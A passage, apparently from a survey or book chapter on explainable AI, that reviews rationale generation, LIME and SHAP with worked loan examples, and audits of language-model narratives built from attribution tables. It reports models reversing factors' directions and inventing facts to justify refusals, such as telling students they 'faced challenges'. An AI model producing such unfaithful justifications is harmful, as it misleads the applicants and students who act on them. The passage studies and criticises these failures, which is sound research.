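To find out whether people liked these explanations, Ehsan, Harrison and their co-authors asked 53 people to imagine that they were trapped under a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food. The participants watched videos of three robots crossing a redrawn Frogger board. All three made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them:

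- The *rationalizing robot* used the network's sentences.
- The *action-declaring robot* announced its move without a reason, as in "I will move right".
- The *numerical robot* displayed the values of its possible moves.

People ranked the robots by how satisfying they found the explanations. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings, the action-declaring robot the most second-place rankings, and the numerical robot the most third-place rankings. All three differences were statistically significant. One participant wrote that the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much.

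Only the numerical robot displayed what had decided the move, and it came last, much as Lyu and colleagues' printout of a network's weights would have. However, no robot in the study put its numbers into words, such as "I moved right because I rated it 8 and moving up only 3", so the participants may have disliked bare numbers more than the true reason.

### A truck the agent could not see

The 2019 paper compared two versions of the network. One had a *focused view*, a window of seven by seven squares around the frog, which was all the agent used to play. The other had a *complete view* of the board. For the same move to the right, the focused version generated the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that the frog wanted to be "more centered", to have more time to react to cars from either side.

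In a first study, 128 people rated explanations of five moves. Each move came with a generated explanation, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers agreed was the best a player gave. Participants rated the explanations from both versions of the network significantly higher than the random ones, and lower than the best human ones, on confidence in the agent, human-likeness, justification and understandability. In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly.

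| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that did something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

People clearly preferred the complete-view explanations, which could more easily be unfaithful. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, acknowledge that they expected the complete view to use information "that the algorithm is not considering". Suppose a truck is five squares to the frog's right, outside the agent's window, and the explanation is that the frog moved up to get away from it. Deleting the truck can't change the move, because the agent would look up the same table entry. The explanation therefore fails a counterfactual test, although a person watching the whole screen would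 find it sensible.

Ehsan and Riedl write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering". It reflects the agent's input, but not how the agent uses that input. A car inside the window may not affect the move, and the network cannot learn which cars do.

In both 2019 studies, human players made the moves and the researchers fed those moves into the network to generate explanations, so there was no agent's decision for the explanations to match. Participants nevertheless wrote that the detailed explanations would let them see how a robot's "mind might be working" and correct the faulty reasoning behind a mistake. The studies measured plausibility well, but many participants valued the explanations for a purpose that requires faithfulness.

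### What the researchers claimed

Ehsan and his co-authors defined *rationalization* as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and stated that the explanation need not reflect the agent's true decision process. They argued that people often lack access to the reasons for their own behaviour and invent plausible ones when asked, yet others still accept these as some insight into their minds. They expected the benefits to be satisfaction, confidence, rapport and speed, and recommended adding other methods where someone needs a more accurate explanation. In 2019, they changed the name to "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

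They also made the stronger claim that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision". Neither paper tests this. The network could provide such insight where the agent and the players happen to respond to the same things, as they often will in Frogger, since both have to avoid cars. But the first paper notes that Q-learning does not learn to play Frogger the way people do. The comparison with human explanations is also weaker than it looks, because a person who rationalizes is at least describing their own behaviour, whereas the network describes an agent's moves in the words of people who made similar moves.

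### Explanations judged by whether people could fix the fault

When a robot stops in a kitchen, a useful explanation helps someone get it going again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, adapted the Frogger network for this purpose but changed its training data. They pointed out in a later paper, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, that sentences from non-expert onlookers could not distinguish faults that look alike. For example, a robot may fail to grasp a carton because its arm can't reach it, something is hiding it, or the robot's vision software has failed to detect it.

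The researchers therefore caused the faults themselves, in a simulation of a robot carrying objects from a table to a counter. They labelled each failure with a sentence that gave its true cause, out of six possible causes. The network's input included the robot's speed, its distance from the object and which of its actions had failed.

They first used handwritten explanations to find out what people needed to know. Among 70 participants, explanations that included the circumstances, such as "because the object is hidden from view", improved diagnosis significantly more than explanations that only named the failed action. Das and colleagues' 2020 paper reports an earlier experiment with 45 people, in which such context also helped people choose the right remedy. But explanations without context also made people more confident in their answers.

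In a simulated office it had not trained on, the network produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average. It sometimes reported that an object was too far away when the robot's motor controller had failed, which could lead a user to move the object instead of fixing the controller.

In the final study, with 41 people, the network's explanations improved diagnosis significantly compared with no explanation. They also improved the choice of remedy, but this just missed significance (p = 0.06), while the improvement from handwritten explanations just reached it (p = 0.04). This is a fairly easy test of understanding, because a sentence that gives the cause nearly answers the question. But it tests accuracy better than the Frogger ratings do, because a fluent sentence with the wrong cause would usually lead to the wrong remedy.

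### When usefulness is enough

An explanation can be useful for some purposes without being faithful. A beginner could learn to play Frogger from sentences such as "the path in front of me was clear so it was safe", whether or not the agent used those reasons, because they are good reasons for a move and the beginner can check them against the screen. Rex's medical arguments could be useful in the same way. Explanations from a character in a game may only need to be entertaining.

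In the 2019 studies, people's confidence in the agent varied between explanations of the same move, so the difference came from the wording and did not reflect how well the agent played. Higher confidence is a benefit if the agent plays well enough to justify it, but the network would produce equally reassuring sentences for an agent that was about to fail. Ehsan and his co-authors proposed adding more and more errors to the explanations to see when confidence and rapport begin to fall, which would also show how inaccurate an explanation can become before people notice.

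One way to separate the two kinds of use is to ask whether users would still benefit if they knew where the sentence came from. The beginner could still learn from it, but someone relying on the robot for food would have much less reason to feel reassured, and someone repairing it would look for another source of information.

### Contradictory explanations from one model

A model can also learn to explain its own decisions from human examples. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested a model that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model was trained on explanations written by people, often in stock forms such as "Just because X, doesn't mean Y".

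The researchers searched for contradictions in three steps:

1. They took one of the model's explanations and turned it into a conflicting statement, for example by deleting "not".
2. A second network, trained to work backwards, proposed a new second sentence that might lead the model to produce that statement.
3. They gave the new sentence to the model and checked whether it produced exactly the conflicting statement.

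Given a first sentence about a man snowboarding, the model predicted that it implied "A guy is outside in the snow" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. It then predicted that the same sentence contradicted "The guy is outside", with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside. Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs. After removing duplicates and allowing for unnatural sentences, the researchers estimated that about 443 remained. A manual search had found none.

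Camburu and colleagues caution that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have reasoned differently in the two cases. This model wrote its explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding was the direct basis for the wrong label. How the model arrived at that statement remains unexplained.

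### Training on what the system does

A learned explanation is more likely to be faithful if its training examples come from the system it explains. In Frogger, researchers could remove one car at a time, run the agent again, and record whether its move changed. They could then reward the explanation network for mentioning the cars whose removal changed the move and leaving out the rest.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a reward of this kind for language models. They insert a word or phrase into a question and set *I* = 1 if it changes the model's answer and *M* = 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is 1 when *I* = *M* and 0 otherwise, so a model gains nothing overall by mentioning everything. Human-written explanations can't provide this reward, because the same word may affect one model and not another,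 and its effect can change during training. Training raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 would be perfect. Training on one kind of insertion helped little or not at all with another, so a good score does not guarantee that the model reports other influences.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly train models on the results of experiments, such as whether removing a hint from a question changes the answer. The models' explanations are still predictions, but someone can check them by repeating the experiment.

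Work on game-playing agents has also moved towards taking the content of explanations from the agent itself. Mark Riedl, who worked on both Frogger papers, later helped to build a text-adventure agent that explains its moves with templates. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes this agent, which stores what it has learned about the game as simple facts and uses them to choose its moves. To explain a move, it puts the facts with the highest attention weights into sentences such as "I have ___". In a study with 40 people, these explanations beat a baseline that quoted phrases from the game's text, although people who preferred the baseline found the templates more robotic. The facts come from the agent's own record, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether removing the selected facts would change the move, and high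 attention alone does not show that it would.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to interpret a user's question, choose a tool to answer it, and explain the result in words. A tool might identify which variables mattered or work out what would have happened under a different action. The reasons therefore come from calculations on the agent, although a language model can still pick the wrong tool or misreport its output.

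## LIME and SHAP: estimating reasons from outside the model

The tools in Kim and colleagues' system need a way to calculate which inputs mattered to a decision. LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods, do this by running the model on altered inputs, without using a record of its steps. They can therefore be used on models with no readable trace, such as large neural networks, and on models whose workings a company keeps secret.

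### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, and presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation. The surrogate only has to imitate the original near the case in question, much as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve. To explain how a program classified a text, LIME takes these steps:

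1. It describes the text by which words are present, whatever form the program itself uses.
2. It makes many altered copies by deleting random words.
3. It runs the program on every copy.
4. It gives a copy more weight the closer it is to the original.
5. It selects a limited number of words and fits a weighted sum that predicts the program's outputs from their presence.

The explanation is the surrogate that solves

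ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the program, *x* is the case, and *g* is a candidate surrogate from the family *G* of simple models. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For texts, it rules out any surrogate that uses more than a set number of words. L is the surrogate's error, Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *z* is an altered copy of *x*, *z*′ lists the words *z* still contains, and π*ₓ*(*z*) is the closeness of *z* to *x*.

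The small loan rule shows how much closeness matters. Let I, D and G equal 1 if an applicant meets the condition on income, debt or guarantor and 0 otherwise, and let approval be 1 and refusal 0. If all eight combinations of conditions have equal weight, the best-fitting sum is −0.25 + 0.75I + 0.25D + 0.25G. Income has the largest weight, which is reasonable because the program approves nobody who fails the income condition. But the applicant with an income of 25,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no guarantor meets none of the conditions, so the surrogate predicts −0.25 where the program's output is 0.

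Now suppose the surrogate is fitted only to combinations one change away from the applicant. The program refuses all of them, so the surrogate fits perfectly with every feature weight at zero. These weights correctly reflect that no single change would reverse the refusal, but they give the applicant no reason for it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This would reveal the first loan surrogate's poor fit, but it would give the second surrogate a perfect score even though that surrogate is useless.

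LIME can still uncover serious faults. In an example from the LIME paper, a program sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". A developer who doubts this explanation can delete the word and run the program again.

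### Dividing an output among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain among the members of a group. In its simplest form, it starts from a *reference* case and changes the inputs one at a time to those of the case being explained, recording how much the output moves at each step. Because the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes, it averages over all possible orders. The resulting attribution for input *i* is its *Shapley value*:

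φ*ᵢ* = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*} of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the values of the case being explained and the other inputs have their reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does.

Shapley values have a property called *local accuracy*, which means that the reference output plus all the attributions equals the model's output. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives an example using FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT's output was 0.94 for a sentence about "strong" earnings "for this quarter" and −0.04 for a neutral reference sentence. The attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", and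 −0.04 + 0.95 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.94.

Local accuracy fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Giving the entire 0.98 to "for this quarter" would also satisfy it. Lundberg and Lee therefore add two conditions. An absent input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's attribution must not fall. They show that only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

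That result applies only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different definitions lead to very different attributions, all of which are Shapley values. The version with a single reference, which they call Baseline Shapley, is easy to calculate by hand.

### The refused loan again

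We first compare our applicant with an approved one who has an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and no guarantor. Neither has a guarantor, so the guarantor input gets zero. If we lower the income first, approval turns into refusal, a change of −1, and raising the debt ratio then makes no difference. If we raise the debt ratio first, that causes the refusal, and lowering the income makes no difference. Averaging the two orders gives income and debt ratio −0.5 each.

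The second reference is an approved applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and a guarantor. The debt ratios are now the same, so income and guarantor share the −1.

| Source of the reasons | Income | Debt ratio | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | checked, failed | not checked | not checked |
| Reference with debt ratio 0.3, no guarantor | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reference with debt ratio 0.5, guarantor | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
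| Average over both references | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The trace is faithful to the execution, in which the program checked income and stopped, while the attributions are faithful to how the rule treats mixtures of two applicants, most of which are not real applicants. Each set of attributions explains why the program refused this applicant but approved a particular other one. This is useful here because it shows that income was not the only obstacle. The attributions also match the two necessary reasons from Darwiche and Ji's method.

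But the numbers don't show whether the applicant has to change both income and debt ratio or only one. Another lender might refuse people only if their income and debt ratio are both unacceptable. Against the first reference, our applicant would again get −0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt, but fixing either would be enough.

The attributions can also be nonzero for an irrelevant feature. The other refused applicant had an income of 25,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and no guarantor, and low income was the only sufficient reason for the refusal. Income correctly gets the full −1 against the first reference. Against the second, income gets −5/6, the debt ratio gets +1/6, and the missing guarantor gets −1/3. A guarantor could not have helped this applicant at any income, because the debt ratio was already acceptable. The −1/3 comes from orders that remove the guarantor while the mixture still has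 the reference's debt ratio of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee's full definition fills in absent inputs from the data, based on the inputs that are present, instead of using a fixed reference. Their practical approximations often treat the inputs as independent. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the full definition can attribute part of the output to an input the model never uses. In their example, the model squares *y* and ignores *x*. In nearly all the data the output is 1 or 4, but in one rare case *x* and *y* are both 5 and the output is 25. Knowing that *x* is 5 reveals that *y* is too, so each gets half of the difference from the average output. A lender that used this version could report a factor it had not considered, which Regulation B forbids.

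### Attributions in a fixed sentence

A programmer can put the largest attributions into a template such as "Refused mainly because of ___ and ___." For our first applicant, the blanks are filled with "income" and "debt ratio" under one reference, and "income" and "lack of a guarantor" under the other. Both sentences report their attributions exactly. For the second applicant, a template that lists everything with a negative attribution could produce "Your income and lack of a guarantor counted against you." That sentence accurately reports correctly calculated attributions, but the applicant will gain nothing by finding a guarantor.

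The template keeps any error in the attributions and makes it harder to notice by presenting an estimate, such as −1/3, as a fact about the decision.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions should depend on a reference, since different references suit different questions, but that researchers must state which one they used. The sentence for the first applicant could begin "Compared with an approved applicant who earns 40,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.3", which would make it accurate, much as naming the baseline would for a scorecard. Naming the reference would not be enough for the second applicant, because a reader would still think that a guarantor might help.

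### When methods disagree about one model

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. The researchers turned these concerns into measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.

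In one test, Krishna and colleagues used a neural network trained on data about defendants and their risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings tended to run in opposite directions for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, where they ranked large patches instead of single pixels, and about 95% of their top patches were the same. The researchers used enough samples that adding more should have made little difference, so random noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

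They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with experience of these methods and asked them which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Newer studies find similar problems. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit model that combines five smaller models. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The SHAP ranking came from 100 applications and the LIME ranking from 50, so some of the difference could be due to the samples. The researchers averaged the two methods' scores to get a more reliable ranking, but concluded that averaging conflicting rankings does not produce a consensus.

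Even methods that agree can leave out something an applicant would want to know. In the same model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan grade, which ranked second and is an internal rating that already reflects credit history. A notice that cited the grade but not the default would be accurate about the model but could mislead the applicant about why the loan was refused.

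*GRANITE* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of cases on which explanations agree, traces disagreement to two choices: how to fill in absent inputs, and how to treat inputs that matter only in combination. By this account, the conflict between our two loan references comes from the first choice. Splitting the −1 evenly between income and debt is an example of the second. On this view, asking which method is right often makes little sense until we decide what question the explanation should answer.

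Some of the variation depends less on the question. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept one model fixed but grouped people's ages into bands before the model received them. SHAP's attributions changed more than LIME's, which is partly legitimate because the model received different numbers. However, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers ran it again, so two applicants with identical details could get different reasons by chance.

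### Copying an agent into a decision tree

A surrogate can also cover all of a system's behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain an agent, such as a simulated rescue robot, from its observed behaviour alone. They train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. For each action, they extract the path of checks the tree followed, turn it into text with a template, and give the text to a language model, which writes an explanation.

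Errors can enter at each stage. The tree copies the agent imperfectly. It matched the agent's action 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue game, 78% in *Pacman* and 75% in BabyAI, a game about finding objects. The system gives no explanation when the two actions differ, which removes the most obvious errors. But the tree may reach the same action through different checks, as two versions of the loan program can refuse the same applicant for different stated reasons. The path may also contain checks that made no difference, and the language model must infer a purpose from the path and can get it wrong.

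The path does limit what the language model infers. In one test, the researchers programmed an engineer robot to explore every room before clearing any rubble, so they knew its strategy. In situations where exploring and clearing rubble would lead to the same move, GPT-4 identified the right strategy in 90% of cases when it had the path. Without the path, it assumed that the robot was trying to clear rubble and never identified the right strategy.

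Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain template version of the path on 29 people. It contained no invented facts, but people liked it less than the language model's explanations and predicted the robot's next move less accurately from it. The researchers had intended the template as a minimum standard. A path could list dozens of checks, so a template that selected the few relevant ones might have done much better. Participants could not reliably spot invented facts in the language model's explanations, so users can't be expected to catch them.

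### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models that people can understand directly. If an explanation reproduced a model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

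A copy can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, so matching outputs are weak evidence that it shares the model's reasons. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) supports her warning. It found that among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed on at least one of the three inputs that SHAP ranked most important.

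Her argument applies most directly to surrogates such as Zhang and colleagues' tree. Baseline Shapley values aren't meant to reproduce the model. The −1/3 for the missing guarantor is a correct measure of how the loan rule treats certain mixtures, but the applicant wanted to know something else. An interpretable model would not solve this by itself, since the loan rule is very simple and its template still misled people. But anyone who can read the rule can work out a better answer.

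The main objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) still present this as a general trend in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, although they accept that simple models can compete on simpler problems. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in a project on New York's electricity grid.

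Pratama and Tseng found a much larger gap. On 6,517 test applications, their combined model would have refused 40 people who repaid their loans, while logistic regression, a standard interpretable model, would have refused 570. Logistic regression also missed 473 defaults, compared with 364 for the combined model. These are a lot of extra errors to accept for readable reasons, and many of the people harmed would be applicants. But they did not test short rule lists or other more flexible interpretable models, so a lender would have to try those before concluding that it needed an opaque one.

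Zhang and colleagues defend approximations by arguing that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be *useful*", like the rough theories people use to predict their pets. This is convincing when the user can easily test the explanation. If LIME is wrong that a program relies on "Posting", the developer loses little, because they can delete the word and see whether the output changes. A loan applicant has no access to the model and may spend months acting on a bad reason. The lender could run the test instead, by adding a guarantor to our second applicant's details at both the old income and a higher one. It would find that the guarantor made no difference and could remove that reason before sending the notice.

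## Language models that turn attribution tables into prose

Attributions can be hard to use even when they are right. In an example from *Explingo* (2024), an early system for putting them into words, a house has a living area of 2,090 square feet, and the SHAP table lists that feature's contribution as 16,382.07. Most buyers would rather read that the large living area raised the predicted price by about 16,000. A template could produce that sentence, but many researchers now use a language model to turn the table into a *narrative* of a paragraph or more.

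The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A predictive model scores the case.
2. SHAP or LIME calculates an attribution for each feature.
3. A program puts the largest few attributions into a prompt, along with the person's details, a description of the data and some instructions.
4. A language model writes the narrative.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative for a refused loan applicant. The narrative gives the 48-month repayment period as the strongest reason, compares it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and adds that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour. All of this matches the prompt. The narrative also says that lenders see longer loans as riskier, which is not in the SHAP table. A SHAP value gives the size and direction of a feature's effect but no reason for it, so the language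 model has to supply one from general knowledge.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish a description, which lists the contributions, from a narrative, which connects them to explain why the model made its prediction. A template can easily produce a description. The connections make a narrative pleasant to read, but they are the part with the least support in the data.

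### Faithful to the table or to the model

A narrative can match the attribution table without matching the predictive model. Researchers in this area mostly measure the match with the table. He and Martens (2026) state in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* that this assumes the SHAP table is fully faithful to the model.

A narrative that is faithful to the attribution table can be less useful to the applicant. For example, one loan applicant got a misleading attribution of −1/3 for having no guarantor. Reporting that value would be faithful to the table but would send the applicant looking for a guarantor, so a narrative that left it out would be more useful.

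Readers can also easily mistake a test of the attribution table for a test of the prose. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, report nearly perfect fidelity and stability for a system that explains predictions about power faults and building energy. They calculate both scores on the SHAP and LIME outputs, before the language model writes anything, so the scores are not evidence that the text is right. Their fidelity score for SHAP measures how closely the attributions add up to the model's output. As with local accuracy, the total can be correct even if the individual attributions are wrong.

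### A loan application with a 94% predicted risk

Pratama and Tseng built the whole pipeline for credit decisions and then checked a narrative line by line. They averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and passed the top four factors, each with its direction, to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. They set it to always choose the most likely next word, so that the same prompt would give the same text.

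The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default.

| Factor | Attribution | What the language model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297, raised risk | nothing |
| Renting | raised risk | raised risk |
| Loan purpose | −0.0720, lowered risk | raised risk |
| Income | −0.0569, lowered risk | raised risk |
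| Age | −0.0092, lowered risk | raised risk |

The narrative was fluent and gave the right overall risk level, but it reversed the direction of effect for three of the four factors it described. It also left out the loan amount, whose attribution was about three times the next largest. An applicant who read it might try to earn more or wait a few years, and would not learn that a smaller loan might help. A US lender that sent it would be citing factors that had counted in the applicant's favour.

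Age was not among the four factors in the prompt, but the prompt also contained the applicant's full profile, including age, so the language model could still write about it. The prompt also included an instruction to compare the case with typical patterns, but no information about other cases. Phi-2 still wrote that the applicant resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership.

Even a narrative that copied the table's four rows exactly would have been a partial account based on a doubtful ranking. SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features. On the eight features in both top tens, their rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.43, which could be chance with so few features (p = 0.18). On average, the top four factors accounted for only 72% of an applicant's total attribution, and the language model did not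 receive the rest.

### Three checks and a fixed sentence

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on every narrative before anyone sends it:

- *Membership*: every feature it names was among the factors in the prompt.
- *Direction*: each feature raises or lowers the risk as its attribution does.
- *Coverage*: it names the factor with the largest attribution.

The audited narrative fails all three. If a narrative fails, Pratama and Tseng recommend that the lender use a fixed template instead. A program that sorts the factors by sign can't accidentally reverse a factor's direction. For this applicant, the template could read "Raised the estimated risk: loan amount, renting. Lowered it: loan purpose, income."

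The template needs a slot for the direction of each factor's effect. Income pushed the risk in the same direction for only 53 of the 100 applications that Pratama and Tseng explained with SHAP. If a programmer ranked factors by size alone and linked income to a stored phrase such as "income too low", the phrase would be wrong for about half of the applicants who received it.

Pratama and Tseng describe the checks as cheap because they need no further model calls or human review. This seems optimistic for free-form prose, because something must first identify "their age, income, and home ownership" as the reasons for a high risk before a program can compare a direction with the table. Other researchers use a second language model for that step. The checks would also miss the invented resemblance to other cases, since income was a real feature and the sentence gave it no direction.

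Pratama and Tseng stress that a single audited case with a very small model gives no error rate. The case does, however, refute the claim in their earlier draft that the narratives accurately reflected the attributions. They suggest auditing several hundred narratives next.

### How often narratives get the table wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a larger audit. They trained predictive models on four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable outcome, such as a refused loan or a place in remedial classes. In late October 2026, five language models wrote a narrative for each person from the top three SHAP features.

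Their three measures come from Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*. *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values that are correct, such as a loan of 48 months. *Sign accuracy* is the share of correct directions, and *rank accuracy* the share of features in the right order of importance. A separate language model extracts these details from the narrative without seeing the table. Each score is then

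accuracy = correct details / (features checked − features with no such detail in the text).

Because of the subtraction, omitting a detail does not lower a narrative's score. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore measure coverage separately. He and Martens count a missing detail as correct, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

The table gives value, sign and rank accuracy, in that order, as percentages.

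| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 98.9 / 98.0 / 84.0 | 100 / 92.7 / 93.0 | 90.0 / 81.0 / 72.3 | 96.1 / 60.5 / 74.0 | 91.7 / 67.8 / 70.3 |
| Saudi employees | 99.9 / 99.3 / 96.3 | 100 / 98.0 / 81.0 | 98.0 / 92.3 / 85.0 | 94.6 / 64.0 / 87.3 | 93.0 / 71.7 / 79.3 |
| Students | 96.9 / 97.7 / 97.7 | 99.5 / 91.7 / 93.7 | 95.3 / 88.0 / 83.3 | 93.0 / 71.0 / 57.3 | 93.5 / 72.1 / 63.0 |
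| Law school | 99.8 / 99.3 / 91.7 | 99.7 / 95.3 / 94.7 | 98.2 / 97.3 / 81.3 | 99.5 / 89.2 / 71.3 | 93.7 / 92.8 / 78.3 |
| All | 98.9 / 98.6 / 92.4 | 99.8 / 94.4 / 90.6 | 95.0 / 89.7 / 80.5 | 95.5 / 71.2 / 72.5 | 92.9 / 76.2 / 72.8 |

All five models copied values well, but the two small ones correctly stated whether a feature counted for or against the person only 71% and 76% of the time. Even these figures overstate their ability, because a model that presented every feature as a reason for refusal would still be right about those that counted against the person. Of the features that counted in the person's favour, the small models presented 51–59% as reasons for refusal, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

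The extraction was fairly reliable, with details fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand. None of the five models that wrote the narratives was among the strongest available by then, so a leading model would probably do better. But some institutions prefer a small model because they can run it themselves and avoid sending applicants' data to another company.

### Expectations and excuses

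Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the errors they could explain to two causes. One is that the language model's prior associations override the table. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. The same tendency appears in an example from He and Martens, in which a student's lack of family support had, according to SHAP, raised the predicted chance of passing, but the language model described it as a disadvantage.

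The other cause is that the language model distorts the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt had lowered the predicted risk of failing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented some of these features as problems, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the data. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

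This can happen because SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to the average prediction, while the decision depends on a threshold. In the study, a predicted risk of 10% was enough for remedial classes. Suppose the average student's predicted risk is 20%, and a particular student's three features lower it by 3, 2 and 1 percentage points. That student's predicted risk is 14%, which is better than average but still over the threshold. The correct explanation for the decision is that the threshold is low. The prompt contained the threshold, but it also required the language model to explain which features most influenced the prediction.

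A carelessly written template would do no better. If it filled the blank in "Assigned mainly because of ___" with the largest attribution regardless of sign, the student would read that the reason was a clean record. A template that accepted only features that raised the risk would leave the blank empty, and the programmer would at least discover the problem.

Pratama and Tseng explain the reversals in their own audit by expectations that high income is good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This fits the error about loan purpose, but not the one about income. The attribution had income lowering the risk, so an expectation that high income is good should have led Phi-2 to agree with it. Phi-2 more likely reversed the effect of income to fit a 94% risk.

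### Who receives the errors

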